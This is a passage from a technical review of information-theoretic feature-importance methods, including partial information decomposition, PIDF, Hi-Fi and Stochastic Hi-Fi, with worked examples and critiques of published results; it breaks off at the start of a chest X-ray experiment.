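Many models produce a continuous output, such as a price or a predicted probability, and always return the same output for the same inputs. The inputs then determine every binary digit of the output. Each digit adds another bit of information, so the mutual information between all the inputs and the output is infinite.

Software will still return a finite number, but that number can reflect the sample size rather than the model. Suppose an analyst records 1,000 samples without rounding, and no value repeats within a column. Each column then seems to determine every other column, so counting frequencies gives a mutual information estimate of log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits, even for two unrelated columns. The KSG estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is about 8.6 bits for 1,000 samples and k = 3.

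One remedy is to add noise to the output. Suppose a model adds two independent standard normal inputs, and the analyst adds noise with standard deviation σ to the sum.

| Noise σ | I(X1;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.792 | +0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.496 | 3.826 | +2.833 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 7.144 | +6.144 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 10.466 | +9.466 |

Once the noise is small, reducing it tenfold adds 3.32 bits to the joint information and the interaction but hardly changes the single scores. By reducing the noise, the analyst can therefore make the model look as synergistic as they like, even though it only adds two numbers. Ehrlich and colleagues use σ = 0.01 in their examples and say that the numerical results depend strongly on this choice, although the overall pattern does not. Redundancy can also be infinite. Kolchinsky shows that this happens in the Gaussian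 case when every input reveals the same aspect of the target without noise.

Binning the output also makes the information finite, but the total then depends on the number of bins. With n equally common bins, the inputs together always give log₂ n bits. If the analyst records only whether the sum of the two inputs is positive, the pair gives 1 bit, each input alone gives 0.279 bits, and the interaction is +0.443 bits. With 1,024 bins, the pair gives 10 bits and the interaction is at least 9 bits.

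If the target for a classifier is a class drawn from the predicted probabilities, the information is finite too, at most log₂ of the number of classes. But the scores depend on the model's confidence, so making every prediction more extreme changes them even if the most probable class stays the same.

The analyst should base a noise level or bin width on something outside the calculation, such as the smallest price difference that matters to a buyer. Comparisons between models or pairs of inputs make sense only at the same setting, and the analyst should repeat them at several settings to see whether the ranking holds.

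### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge an estimate:

- The estimator and its settings. These include the bins, k or network size, any rescaling of the inputs, the bias correction, and any noise or binning applied to the output. For a BROJA solver, add the remaining optimality gap.
- The sample size, with the number of possible combinations for counted data or the number of dimensions for Gaussian formulas. If the samples are not independent, the report should describe how they are related.
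- The null distribution. The report should say what the analyst shuffled and how often, and give the mean and spread of the shuffled values next to the original estimate, along with the number of pairs tested.
- The spread over repeated runs. For neural estimators, the analyst should vary the random starting point of the network as well as the samples, because either can change the result.
- A test with planted structure, at the same sample size and information level as the real analysis. For example, the analyst can shuffle two real input columns separately, which makes them independent, and define a target that is 1 when exactly one of the two values is above its median. The true single scores are then 0 and the true interaction is +1 bit. Flipping the target at random in 20% of cases lowers the interaction to 0.278 bits, which tests whether the estimator can still find a weaker effect.

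## Describing how the features of a dataset work together

A real dataset can have dozens of columns, so an analyst must choose which combinations of inputs to measure. Because the methods in this section use the true label as the target, their results describe the dataset rather than a particular model. The methods differ mainly in how they search for combinations.

### Interaction graphs

Jakulin and Bratko's interaction graph covers single inputs and pairs. An analyst builds it in three steps:

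1. Compute the mutual information between each input and the label, divide it by the label's entropy, and write the percentage in the input's node.
2. Compute the interaction information of each pair of inputs with the label and convert it to a percentage in the same way.
3. Draw links for the largest values, whatever their sign. Dashed lines show negative values and solid arrows show positive ones.

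The values of two nodes and the link between them add up to the share of the label's uncertainty that the two inputs remove together. In Jakulin and Bratko's graph of census data, where the label is a person's salary, the person's role in the family removes 20.7% of the uncertainty and marital status removes 19.6%. The link between them is −19.0%, so together they remove 20.7 + 19.6 − 19.0 = 21.3%. Once the family role is known, marital status removes only another 0.6 percentage points of the uncertainty.

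Their graph of mushroom data, where the label is whether a mushroom is edible, contains a large synergy. Stalk shape alone removes 0.75% of the uncertainty about the label, and the shape of the stalk's root alone removes 13.4%. The link between them is +55.5%, so together they remove almost 70%. An analyst who ranked the inputs by their individual scores would probably discard stalk shape.

The addition works only for two inputs at a time. A mushroom's odour alone removes 90.6% of the uncertainty, so the stalk and root can remove at most another 9.4 percentage points, despite the large link between those two. Jakulin and Bratko note that the contributions of odour, stalk and root add up to 120% of the uncertainty, because the sum counts some of the information twice. A graph of pairs can also miss a synergy. If the label is the parity of three independent bits, every node and link is zero.

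The percentages come from frequency counts without a bias correction. Jakulin and Bratko warn that analyzing only 100 rows will produce many positive interactions, few of them significant. This agrees with the bias formula in the previous section. Anyone drawing such a graph today should add a permutation test for the links.

### Selecting inputs one at a time

Many analysts want a short list of inputs that together predict the label, Y, well. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) uses PID to explain what makes an input worth adding to such a list. It treats the inputs already selected, S, as one combined input, so the PID equations for two inputs apply. For a candidate F, I(F;Y|S) is its unique information plus its synergy with S, while I(F;Y) is its unique information plus its redundancy with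 S.

A candidate input should score highly if it adds new information, either by itself or in combination with the inputs already on the list, and repeating what the list already provides should not raise its score. Conditional mutual information meets both requirements, unlike plain mutual information, which meets neither. This holds for every PID definition, so the choice of definition doesn't affect which inputs the method selects. The definition matters only when the analyst splits a score into its unique and synergistic parts, for which Wollstadt and colleagues used BROJA.

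The procedure starts with an empty list. In each round it adds the candidate with the highest conditional mutual information, if that value passes a permutation test, and it stops when no candidate passes. It then removes any input from the list that no longer adds significant information to what the others provide.

In a small worked example, the label depends on a hidden signal. X1 is a noisy reading of the signal, X2 is a poorer reading, and the third input is a recording of the noise in X1. The procedure selects X1 first. In the second round, X2 scores low because its information is mostly redundant with X1. The noise recording gives no information about the label by itself, but it scores high because an observer can use it to correct X1. PID therefore explains why the procedure chooses an apparently useless input over an informative one.

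Another of their simulations shows why it is risky to drop an input just because it is correlated with another. X2 has the same distribution in both classes, so it gives no information about the class on its own. Within each class, its correlation with X1 is −0.89, so an observer can use X2 to subtract much of the random variation in X1. The covariances in the simulation imply that the class averages of X1 are 3.2 standard deviations apart before this subtraction and 7.1 after it. Wollstadt and colleagues found little redundancy between the two inputs and some synergy.

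The two scores were compared on simulated data with known relevant inputs, using 1,000 samples and 100 repetitions. Friedman I to III are standard test formulas for regression.

| Simulated data | Relevant inputs found with conditional mutual information | With plain mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman I | 100% | 81.0% |
| Friedman II | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Friedman III | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Time series with redundant and synergistic inputs | 99.6% | 54.7% |

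The low figure for Friedman II is less serious than it looks, because the conditional score usually selected two of the four relevant inputs, and a nearest-neighbour predictor had a lower error with those two than with any other subset. The score does fail on Friedman III, where the information is almost entirely synergistic, so hardly any input passes the test in the first round.

The cause is clearest with exclusive-or, where both inputs score zero in the first round, so the procedure stops with an empty list and never tests them together. The procedure selected the noise recording in the worked example only because the recording's partner was informative alone and was already on the list. Starting with all the inputs and removing them one by one would solve this problem, but Wollstadt and colleagues rejected this approach because it requires estimating information in too many dimensions.

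### PIDF's three quantities

PIDF, the method of Westphal and colleagues, does start with all the inputs. It describes each input Fi by three numbers:

- The mutual information I(Fi;Y).
- The feature-wise synergy, which is the most that knowing other inputs can raise this value. It is the maximum of I(Fi;Y|P) − I(Fi;Y) over all subsets P of the other inputs.
- The feature-wise redundancy, which is the maximum of I(Fi;Y|P) minus I(Fi;Y|all other inputs).

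Mutual information plus synergy is the most information that Fi can add to any subset of the other inputs. Subtracting the redundancy from this sum gives the information Fi adds when all the other inputs are known.

Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of F1 and F2, and F3 is a copy of F1. F1 gives 0 bits about Y alone, 1 bit when F2 is known, and 0 bits when both F2 and F3 are known. PIDF therefore assigns it 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy, which describes F1's role well. But the interaction information between F1 and the other two inputs taken together is zero, because the synergy with F2 and the redundancy with F3 cancel.

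PIDF cannot separate synergy and redundancy that involve the same partner, so its values for mutual information, synergy and redundancy are not PID atoms, despite the method's name. With only two inputs, it reports positive interaction information as synergy and the absolute value of negative interaction information as redundancy, so at least one of the two is always zero. In the earlier example, one bit of the target is present in both inputs and another is their exclusive-or. PIDF gives each input 1 bit of mutual information, no synergy and no redundancy, as it would for two independent inputs.

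### The search for the most synergistic subset

With 20 inputs, each has 524,288 possible subsets of partners, too many to check. PIDF uses a shortcut for each input Fi:

1. Rank the other inputs by their mutual information with Fi, highest first, and put all of them in a set P.
2. Take the next input Fj in the ranking and compute θ = I(Fi;Y|P) − I(Fi;Y|P without Fj).
3. If θ is positive, Fj makes Fi more informative and stays in P. If θ is negative, Fj duplicates some of what Fi provides, so remove it from P and add the size of θ to the redundancy of Fi, labelled with Fj's name.
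4. After the last input, treat P as the most synergistic subset and use it to compute the synergy.

Westphal and colleagues estimate every mutual information five times, using different random seeds on the same data, because the neural estimator MINE gives slightly different results each time. They report removing an input only if they are 95% certain that θ is negative. Because the data stay the same, this threshold protects against unstable training of the network but not against a pattern that exists only by chance in the sample. Ruling out such a pattern would require a permutation test or fresh data.

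The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of inputs. Six inputs need 30 comparisons and 60 inputs need 3,540. Each comparison requires several estimates, repeated five times. The two six-input datasets in the paper, with 1,000 rows each, took 45 minutes on a graphics processor. A faster estimator cut the time to about a tenth, but its values show only the relative size of each quantity.

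PIDF first selects every input whose mutual information plus synergy exceeds its redundancy. It then goes through the remaining inputs from the highest to the lowest value of that sum, and adds each one unless it shares information with an input already selected.

### Tests with known answers

Westphal and colleagues tested this selection on eight synthetic datasets. They compared it with the method of Wollstadt and colleagues, with TERC (an earlier elimination method from their own group), and with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one column worsens a trained model's predictions.

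| Dataset | PIDF | Wollstadt and colleagues | TERC | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies and an independent input | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Exclusive-or | Correct | Selects nothing | Correct | Correct |
| One input equal to the sum of two others | Correct | Correct | Selects the two | Selects all three |
| Wollstadt and colleagues' worked example | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
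| Whether three bits are equal, with three copies of one bit | Correct | Selects nothing | Correct | Misses one |
| Whether three bits are equal, with a copy of each bit | Correct | Selects nothing | Correct | Selects all six |
| Inputs related through a hidden cause | Correct | Correct | Correct | Selects all four |
| Simulated genes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Misses one |

PIDF matches the paper's answers every time. Wollstadt and colleagues' method fails on the three datasets in which no input gives any information on its own, as expected from the way it searches. But the tests are small, with two to six inputs, and Westphal and colleagues designed three of the datasets themselves to illustrate problems that PIDF solves.

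The paper's answer for the dataset with a hidden cause also looks wrong. The label is a hidden variable A plus a little noise. One input is the label plus more noise, another is A + B, and a third is B. The paper counts a single input as the correct selection. But according to its formulas, subtracting B from A + B recovers A, which gives 2.1 bits about the label, while the noisy copy of the label gives at most 1.1 bits. By PIDF's definition, B should have a large synergy with A + B, yet PIDF gives B no importance, which the paper presents as a success. The formula for the fourth input contains an obvious misprint, so the experiment may have used different formulas. If the other formulas are correct, PIDF missed the largest synergy in the dataset.

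Westphal and colleagues also tested PIDF on real data with a known redundancy. They duplicated one column in each of three datasets: longitude in California housing, diameter in measurements of abalone (a shellfish), and density in white wine. The mutual information and synergy of each duplicated column stayed about the same, but PIDF now marked the column's information as redundant. This is good evidence that PIDF detects exact copies among correlated real inputs. They did not add a known synergy to the real data in the same way.

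### Plausible stories about real data

The other results on real data can't be checked against known answers, so they come with explanations instead. In the California housing data, PIDF finds that longitude and latitude each give little information about house prices alone but are synergistic, because together they specify a location. This is very likely correct, since *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses a different method and also finds that the two coordinates are of limited use alone but highly predictive together.

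PIDF also finds that proximity to the ocean is redundant only with longitude. Westphal and colleagues explain this by placing the coast to the east, but California's coast is to the west. It also runs diagonally, so distance from the ocean depends on latitude as well. The finding may still be correct, but the explanation does not support it. König and colleagues find that longitude and latitude together can replace ocean proximity, which fits the state's geography better.

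Westphal and colleagues analysed the activity of ten genes linked to breast cancer, in patients with and without the disease. Using PIDF, they found that the gene CDK6 is synergistic with several others. They suggest this is because CDK6 regulates other genes, so its activity matches theirs in healthy cells but not in cancer cells, where it is overactive. Recognising the cancer would then require knowing the activity of both CDK6 and another gene. This hypothesis is reasonable, and such a mismatch would produce synergy. But they proposed it after seeing the result, and they might have found an equally good explanation for a different gene with many links. A stronger test would be to predict the synergistic pairs from what biologists know about CDK6, then check them in a second group of patients.

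### When two inputs jointly duplicate a third

PIDF's shortcut assumes that other inputs may duplicate Fi individually but do not combine synergistically to duplicate it. Formally, the information that a set of inputs gives about Fi is at most what one member gives plus what the rest give. Westphal and colleagues describe exceptions as a limit case.

Exclusive-or is such an exception. Let F2 and F3 be independent fair bits, let F1 be their exclusive-or, and let the label Y equal F1. For F1, the algorithm runs as follows:

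1. The mutual information I(F1;Y) is 1 bit.
2. F2 and F3 each have zero mutual information with F1, so the ranking is a tie. Suppose F2 comes first.
3. With F2 and F3 known, F1 adds nothing. With only F3 known, it adds 1 bit. So θ = 0 − 1 = −1, and the algorithm removes F2 and assigns 1 bit of redundancy to it.
4. With F3 known, F1 adds 1 bit, and with nothing known it also adds 1 bit. So θ = 0, and F3 receives no redundancy.

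The total of 1 bit is correct, but its label is wrong. The label suggests that F2 can replace F1, although F2 alone gives no information about Y. If F3 is ranked first, it receives the whole bit instead. An analyst who trusted the label and kept only F2 would lose all the information about Y. F1 alone would be enough, but the selection procedure keeps all three inputs because no two of them share any information, so none appears to duplicate another.

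The problem also appears in the paper's own test set. In the third row of the table, F0 is the sum of two independent bits, F1 and F2, and the label equals F0. F1 and F2 each give 0.5 bits of information about F0, but together they give 1.5, which violates the assumption. PIDF still selects the correct input, but it assigns 1 bit of redundancy to whichever of F1 and F2 it removes first and 0.5 bits to the other, although the two play identical roles.

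The paper is also inconsistent about what happens when θ is zero. Its pseudocode removes Fj, while the text requires θ to be reliably negative. Each rule fails in some cases:

- Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of F1 and F2, and there are two copies of F1. Removing one copy changes nothing while the other remains, so under the stricter rule both stay and F1 receives neither synergy nor redundancy. Removing inputs at zero gives the correct result.
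- Return to the example with Y = F1, and run the algorithm for F2 with F3 first in the ranking. Because F1 already determines Y, removing F3 changes nothing, so θ is zero. If the algorithm removes F3 for that reason, it misses the 1 bit of synergy between F2 and F3. The stricter rule gives the correct result.

With about ten inputs or fewer, an analyst can avoid these problems by checking every subset of partners for each input. With ten inputs, each has 512 such subsets. With more inputs, it helps to repeat the search in different orders and report a redundancy label only if it stays the same in all of them.

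### Hi-Fi: retraining models on subsets

The original Hi-Fi replaces information with prediction error. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, start from a common importance score called LOCO (leave one covariate out). It is the reduction in mean squared error when a model trained on a set z of inputs is retrained with X added:

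L(X|z) = error with z − error with z and X.

This plays the same role as conditional mutual information. The score depends on which other inputs are in z, and Hi-Fi uses three values of it: L(X) with no other inputs, the smallest value over all sets z, and the largest. The decomposition is

unique = smallest value,

redundant = L(X) − smallest value,

synergistic = largest value − L(X).

The three parts add up to the largest value. Testing every set requires too much retraining, so Hi-Fi adds one input at a time to z, each time choosing the one that lowers (or raises) the score most. It stops when shuffled copies of the chosen input have a similar effect.

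The main experiment has seven inputs with known roles. The target is

Y = a1 + b1 + c + d1·d2 + a little noise.

The model does not receive a1 or b1. It receives a2 and a3, which correlate with a1 at 0.5 and 0.3, and b2 and b3, which correlate with b1 in the same way. The groups differ only in one sign: the correlation between a2 and a3 is −0.5, while that between b2 and b3 is +0.5. The inputs c, d1 and d2 are independent. If all of them have a variance of 1, the definitions give these exact values, in units of variance:

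| Input | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.313 |
| a3 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.313 |
| b2 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0 |
| b3 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 and d2, each | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues recovered this pattern from simulated data. LOCO with all other inputs included underestimated b2 and b3, and scoring each input alone missed the synergies. The example also shows that inputs can be synergistic even if the model doesn't multiply them. The best prediction of a1 is a weighted sum of a2 and a3, which are synergistic because their errors tend to go in opposite directions and cancel.

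Hi-Fi uses squared error, which avoids a problem with information measures. In the earlier example of a model that adds two independent inputs, the interaction information grew without limit as the noise fell. The reductions in squared error from the two inputs add up, so Hi-Fi finds no synergy. But Hi-Fi's results depend on the scale of the target. If the target is the product of two independent positive inputs, Hi-Fi finds synergy, but taking the logarithm of the target turns the product into a sum and removes the synergy. The logarithm doesn't change the mutual information.

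Also, Hi-Fi can find only patterns that the chosen type of model can represent. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues used a model with squares of inputs and products of pairs of inputs because they knew the target contained d1·d2. A linear model would have given both d1 and d2 a score of zero. They recommend repeating the analysis with several types of model.

Hi-Fi's step-by-step search can also miss some combinations of inputs, though fewer than the search used by Wollstadt and colleagues. It searches separately for partners of each input, including inputs that are uninformative alone, so it can find exclusive-or. It misses three-way parity because adding either partner alone does not help, and the search stops before it tries both. PIDF can find this pattern because it starts with all the inputs present. On their own datasets, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues also searched every subset of inputs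 and got the same results as with the step-by-step search.

They applied Hi-Fi to 4,752,682 simulated measurements of protons and pions, two kinds of particle. Velocity had a large unique part and was synergistic with momentum, which had only a small unique part. Physics predicts this result because the two particles have different masses, and one can calculate a particle's mass from its velocity and momentum together but not from either alone. The result is stronger evidence than the CDK6 explanation because the formula for mass existed before the analysis. Their wine data are closer to the CDK6 case. Density was synergistic with residual sugar, perhaps because alcohol lowers density and sugar raises it, so someone who knows the sugar content can estimate the alcohol from the density.

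*Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) extends Hi-Fi to single cases. It still requires fitting models with and without the input being assessed, unlike Aghilar and colleagues' Stochastic Hi-Fi.

### Separating interactions from correlations

Hi-Fi does not distinguish the synergy of a2 and a3, which comes from a correlation, from the synergy of d1 and d2, which comes from a product. König and colleagues separate these two sources with a method called DIP. They train the best model they can on two groups of inputs, then the best additive model, which can use any function of each group but can only add the results. The extra variance that the full model explains is the contribution of interactions. The rest of the difference between the joint score and the sum of the separate scores comes from dependence between the groups. DIP attributes the whole effect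 to interaction for d1 and d2, and to dependence for a2 and a3.

They also show that prediction scores alone are not enough to make this distinction, even if the analyst has them for every subset. Let X1 and X2 be normal variables with a variance of 1, and compare two datasets:

- Y = X1 + X2, where the inputs are independent.
- Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.5.

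In both datasets, each input alone explains 50% of the variance of Y and the two together explain 100%, so Hi-Fi finds only unique contributions from the two inputs. In the second dataset, however, the best additive model explains only 74% of the variance. The other 26% comes from interactions, which don't appear in the scores because the overlap between the correlated inputs exactly cancels them. An analyst who relied on these scores to choose an additive model would lose about a quarter of the predictable variance.

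## Testing which inputs a trained model uses

Hi-Fi trains a new model for every set of inputs it tests. Stochastic Hi-Fi, which Aghilar and colleagues developed for deployed models, computes the same three scores by replacing some of the existing model's inputs and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

### From replaced inputs to three scores

The method takes one case x with its target y and goes through these steps:

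1. Choose a coalition S. Keep its inputs as they are and replace all the others with a sample Z from the background distribution.
2. Run the model, record the loss, and repeat with more background samples. The average is the coalition's loss, L(S) = E[loss(f(xS, Zrest), y)].
3. For an input i and every coalition C without it, compute the gain from adding i: gain(i|C) = L(C) − L(C with i).
4. Pick out the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the stand-alone gain, which is the gain when all the other inputs are replaced.

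As in the original Hi-Fi, an input's unique score is its smallest gain, its redundant score is its stand-alone gain minus its smallest gain, and its synergistic score is its largest gain minus its stand-alone gain. The scores measure how much the input helps the model to be right if the target is the true label. If the target is instead the model's own output on the complete case, they measure how much the input shapes that output, whether or not it is correct.

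The bank's AND rule shows how this works. The target is the model's own decision, the loss is 1 if the decision changes and 0 otherwise, and the replacement values are independent fair bits. The second row of the table uses an OR rule, which approves anyone with a steady income or a clean record.

| Rule and applicant | Loss with neither input, income only, record only, both | Income's unique, redundant, synergistic score |
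|---|---|---|
| AND, steady income and clean record | 3/4, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 0, 1/4 |
| OR, steady income and clean record | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/4, 0 |
| AND, steady income and bad record | 1/4, 1/2, 0, 0 | −1/4, 0, 1/4 |

For the first applicant, income reduces the loss by 1/4 on its own and by 1/2 once the record is included, so it has some synergy with the record. For the second, either input is enough for an approval, so all of income's gain is redundant. The interventional interaction information in an earlier section was +0.189 for both rules, so it could not distinguish them.

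In the third row, the bank refuses the applicant because of the bad record. A steady income alone makes approval look more likely, so adding income first increases the loss and the unique score is negative. Income never reduces this applicant's loss, and the synergistic score is positive only because adding income no longer increases the loss once the record is known.

AND and OR get different scores only in individual cases. Averaging the losses over all four kinds of applicant before finding the smallest and largest gains gives (1/8, 0, 1/8) for both rules. Scoring each applicant first and then averaging the scores gives (1/16, 1/16, 3/16) for both rules. Because the order of these steps changes the scores, a report should state it. Aghilar and colleagues store separate coalition losses for each case in most of their work but average over prompts in their language-model experiment.

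### When the scores are in bits

A gain has the units of the loss. Aghilar and colleagues state that their decomposition recovers classical PID when the loss is cross-entropy, but cross-entropy alone does not guarantee this. As with SAGE, a gain equals the conditional mutual information I(Xi;Y|XC) if the analyst averages the model's predictions over the background samples before computing the loss and that average is the true probability of the target given the inputs in the coalition. The analyst also has to average the losses over all cases before comparing gains. With two inputs, the scores are then the PID that sets redundancy to its lower limit, as Van Santen and colleagues showed for Hi-Fi.

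Stochastic Hi-Fi instead computes the loss for each background sample and then averages the losses, which lets it update a running average one sample at a time. Aghilar and colleagues also prefer this order because it measures how badly the deployed model performs on scrambled inputs.

The difference can be large. Suppose a label matches the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits 90% of the time, and a model assigns that value a probability of 90%. The two inputs together give 0.531 bits about the label. If one input is missing, the averaged prediction is 50% and the loss is 1 bit. Adding the input lowers the loss to 0.469 bits, so the gain is the correct 0.531 bits. Stochastic Hi-Fi instead computes the loss for each sample before averaging. The loss is 0.152 bits when the prediction is correct and 3.322 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.737. The gain is then 1.268 bits, which is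 more than the label's entropy of 1 bit. If the model assigned its predictions a probability of 100%, the average loss with an input missing would be infinite.

Aghilar and colleagues use squared loss for their tabular data, so their scores are not in bits in either order. The scores can be used to compare inputs of one model under one loss and one background, but they are not comparable with the values in bits from earlier sections.

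### Three-input exclusive-or

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single number for each pair of inputs, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy, cannot describe how inputs work together. They mainly criticize Shapley interaction indices, which extend the Shapley value from single inputs to groups.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when it keeps the inputs in S and the rest come from the background. For two inputs i and j and a coalition T of other inputs, the interaction in that context is

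Δij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

Δij(T) is the extra change in output from adding both inputs i and j to a coalition T, a set of other inputs, beyond the changes from adding each separately. The Shapley Interaction Index, due to Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, is a weighted average of Δij(T) over all coalitions T. With n inputs, a coalition of size t has weight (n − t − 2)! t! / (n − 1)!.

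The test case is a model that computes the parity of three independent fair bits. If any bit is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v is 1/2 for every coalition except the complete one, where it equals the output. The index for inputs 1 and 2 averages their interaction over two equally weighted contexts, with input 3 missing and with it present. When input 3 is missing, all four values of v are 1/2 and the interaction is 0. When it is present, the interaction is the output minus 1/2. The index is therefore +1/4 if the output is 1 and −1/4 if it is 0, and the same holds for the other pairs.

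Other indices distribute the effect differently. An analyst who uses them has to choose a maximum order, the size of the largest group that gets a score, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that the scores depend on this choice. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps groups below the maximum order free of larger interactions and puts whatever is left over into the groups of maximum size. *Faith-Shap* (2022) objects that this makes both kinds of score less faithful to the model. It instead chooses the scores whose sums best approximate v for all coalitions. Working out the definitions for three-input parity gives the following values:

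| Index | Each pair, maximum order 2 | Each pair, maximum order 3 | The triple, maximum order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Interaction Index | ±1/4 | ±1/4 | ±1/2 |
| k-SII, a version whose scores add up to the total effect | ±1/4 | 0 | ±1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 | ±1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 | ±1/2 |

Stochastic Hi-Fi with squared loss gives each input (0, 0, 1/2), where the last number is the synergy. The loss is 1/2 whenever any input is missing and 0 when all three are present, so adding an input reduces the loss only if the other two are already present. Averaging the predictions before computing the loss would halve the synergy to 1/4.

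Aghilar and colleagues state in a theorem that "faithful" indices, among which they count Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair zero and so miss the synergy. "Projective" indices, such as the Shapley Interaction Index, give each pair ±1/4 and so make a three-way effect look like three pairwise ones. The table shows that the faithful indices give every pair zero only if their maximum order is at least three. An index of order three also scores the triple, and gives it the full ±1/2. The zeros for the pairs are then correct, since no pair has an effect without the third input. The synergy is lost only if the analyst computes the index to order three and discards the triple's score.

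Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem covers one system and is not a universal impossibility result, though they expect similar failures where all the interaction involves three or more inputs. They answer the suggestion to score larger groups by saying that such methods still give one number per group, without separating unique, redundant and synergistic parts. This is true, but scores for groups of every size together preserve all the information in v, because an analyst can add them up to recover v for every coalition. The same calculation on the coalition losses would yield the three Hi-Fi scores. The practical objection to scoring every group is that there are too many groups.

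Hi-Fi's scores also do not show whether an input needs one partner or two, because each input again scores (0, 0, 1/2) for the exclusive-or of two inputs. An analyst can find out by recording the coalition in which the largest gain occurs, as the original Hi-Fi does.

### Recovery on synthetic data

The theorem assumes a perfect model. Aghilar and colleagues also trained small neural networks on data with known structure, from five random starting points per dataset, and compared Stochastic Hi-Fi's scores with the inputs' known roles. The most informative dataset has eight continuous inputs: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, one input with a unique effect and a synergistic triple. The pair scores in the table are based on the loss counterpart of interaction information. This counterpart is the gain from adding both inputs together minus the gains from adding each separately. Its largest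 positive value over all contexts is the pair's synergy, and the size of its most negative value is the pair's redundancy.

| Score | Correlation with the known roles (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Unique, for each input | 0.978 ± 0.022 |
| Synergistic, for each input | 0.846 ± 0.125 |
| Redundant, for each input | 0.185 ± 0.464 |
| Synergy, for each pair | 0.912 ± 0.058 |
| Redundancy, for each pair | 0.261 ± 0.109 |

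The paper's main text gives only the first and fourth rows, both above the 0.9 threshold that Aghilar and colleagues had set in advance. The remaining rows, in an appendix, show that the method hardly recovered redundancy, although its main purpose is to separate redundancy from synergy.

The redundancy result may still describe the networks correctly. Suppose the label is a fair bit and two inputs are copies of it. With independent replacement and squared loss, a network that outputs the average of the copies has a unique score of 1/8 and a redundant score of 1/8 for each input. A network that uses only the first copy has a unique score of 1/2 for that input and no redundancy for either input. Training can produce either network, depending on the random start, so the scores can vary between runs and differ from the inputs' roles in the data. Testing the redundancy score itself would require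 a network whose internal use of the two inputs is known.

The paper's abstract highlights another number from the synthetic data, "up to 411× larger interaction-magnitude recovery ratios". The ratio comes from networks trained on three-input exclusive-or and is

(|unique score of i| + |synergy of i and j| + |redundancy of i and j|) / |interaction index of i and j|.

The ratio compares the sizes of the scores, so a method that doubled all its scores would double the ratio without becoming more accurate. With the theorem's exact values, the ratio for the Shapley Interaction Index is (0 + 1/2 + 0) / (1/4) = 2. A ratio of 411 would require an index of about 0.001. Such a small index probably comes from averaging, because the index is +1/4 in half the cases and −1/4 in the other half, and the signed values nearly cancel when averaged.

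For indices that give pairs exactly zero, a perfect model's ratio would be infinite, so a finite ratio measures the network's small errors. The published ratios also fit poorly with the theorem's two groups. Faith-Shap, which should give zero, has a ratio of 411.88, and the Shapley Interaction Index, which should give ±1/4, has a ratio of 411.14. One would expect ratios this close if the experiment used a maximum order of 2, where both indices give ±1/4.

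### Too many coalitions

A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ coalitions, and each needs many background samples. Suppose a model has ten inputs and losses between 0 and 1, and an analyst wants all 1,024 estimated average losses to be within 0.05 of their true values with 95% probability. Aghilar and colleagues' bound requires about 2,100 samples per coalition, or 2.2 million runs of the model for a single case. Even then, the unique score could be off by 0.1 and the other two by 0.2. The bound allows for the worst case, and in practice the software stops sampling a coalition once its confidence interval is narrow enough.

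For larger models, the software samples only some coalitions. It picks one at random 20% of the time and otherwise favours those it has sampled least. If it misses the coalition to which an input adds least, the smallest gain it finds is too large, so the unique score is too high and the redundant score too low. If it misses the coalition with the largest gain, the synergistic score is too low. When coverage is incomplete, a high unique score is therefore less trustworthy than a high redundant or synergistic score.

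Sampling error biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because the smallest of many noisy gains tends to be one with a large negative error. Suppose a model has ten inputs and ignores one of them. That input has 512 gains, all of which are truly zero. If each estimated gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the smallest will be about −0.03 and the largest about +0.03, so the input will appear to have a negative unique score and some synergy. Aghilar and colleagues say that a negative estimate reliably indicates a negative true value, but this holds only if the losses are accurate.

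They also propose checking that the unique score stays below zero after adding two standard deviations, measured across repeated runs. The ignored input would pass this check, because its smallest gain is close to −0.03 in every run, with a standard deviation of about 0.004. A better check uses half the samples to find the context with the smallest gain and the other half to estimate the gain in that context.

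Comparing coalitions on the same background samples reduces the noise, because an input the model ignores then has a gain of exactly zero. Aghilar and colleagues do this for pairs of inputs by running all four coalitions in the pair formula on one batch of samples. This reduced the variance of the pair values by a median factor of 886 in their language-model experiment, but slightly increased it on three-input exclusive-or.

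The choice of background also changes the scores. In the example network that averages two copies, the redundant score doubles from 1/8 to 1/4 if the replacement values come from the same row, which keeps the copies equal. Aghilar and colleagues compared uniform random values with values resampled from the data on their three tabular datasets. The median change was 9.8% for redundancy and 5.4% for synergy, and the rankings stayed stable. They recommend trying several plausible backgrounds and reporting how the scores change.

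### Chest X-rays

To test the method on images, Aghilar and colleagues used a neural network that detects diseases in chest X-rays. They divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and treated each patch as an input. The 196 patches form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions, which the software sampled for 1,000 steps per image. The 880 images come with boxes that mark where the disease is.

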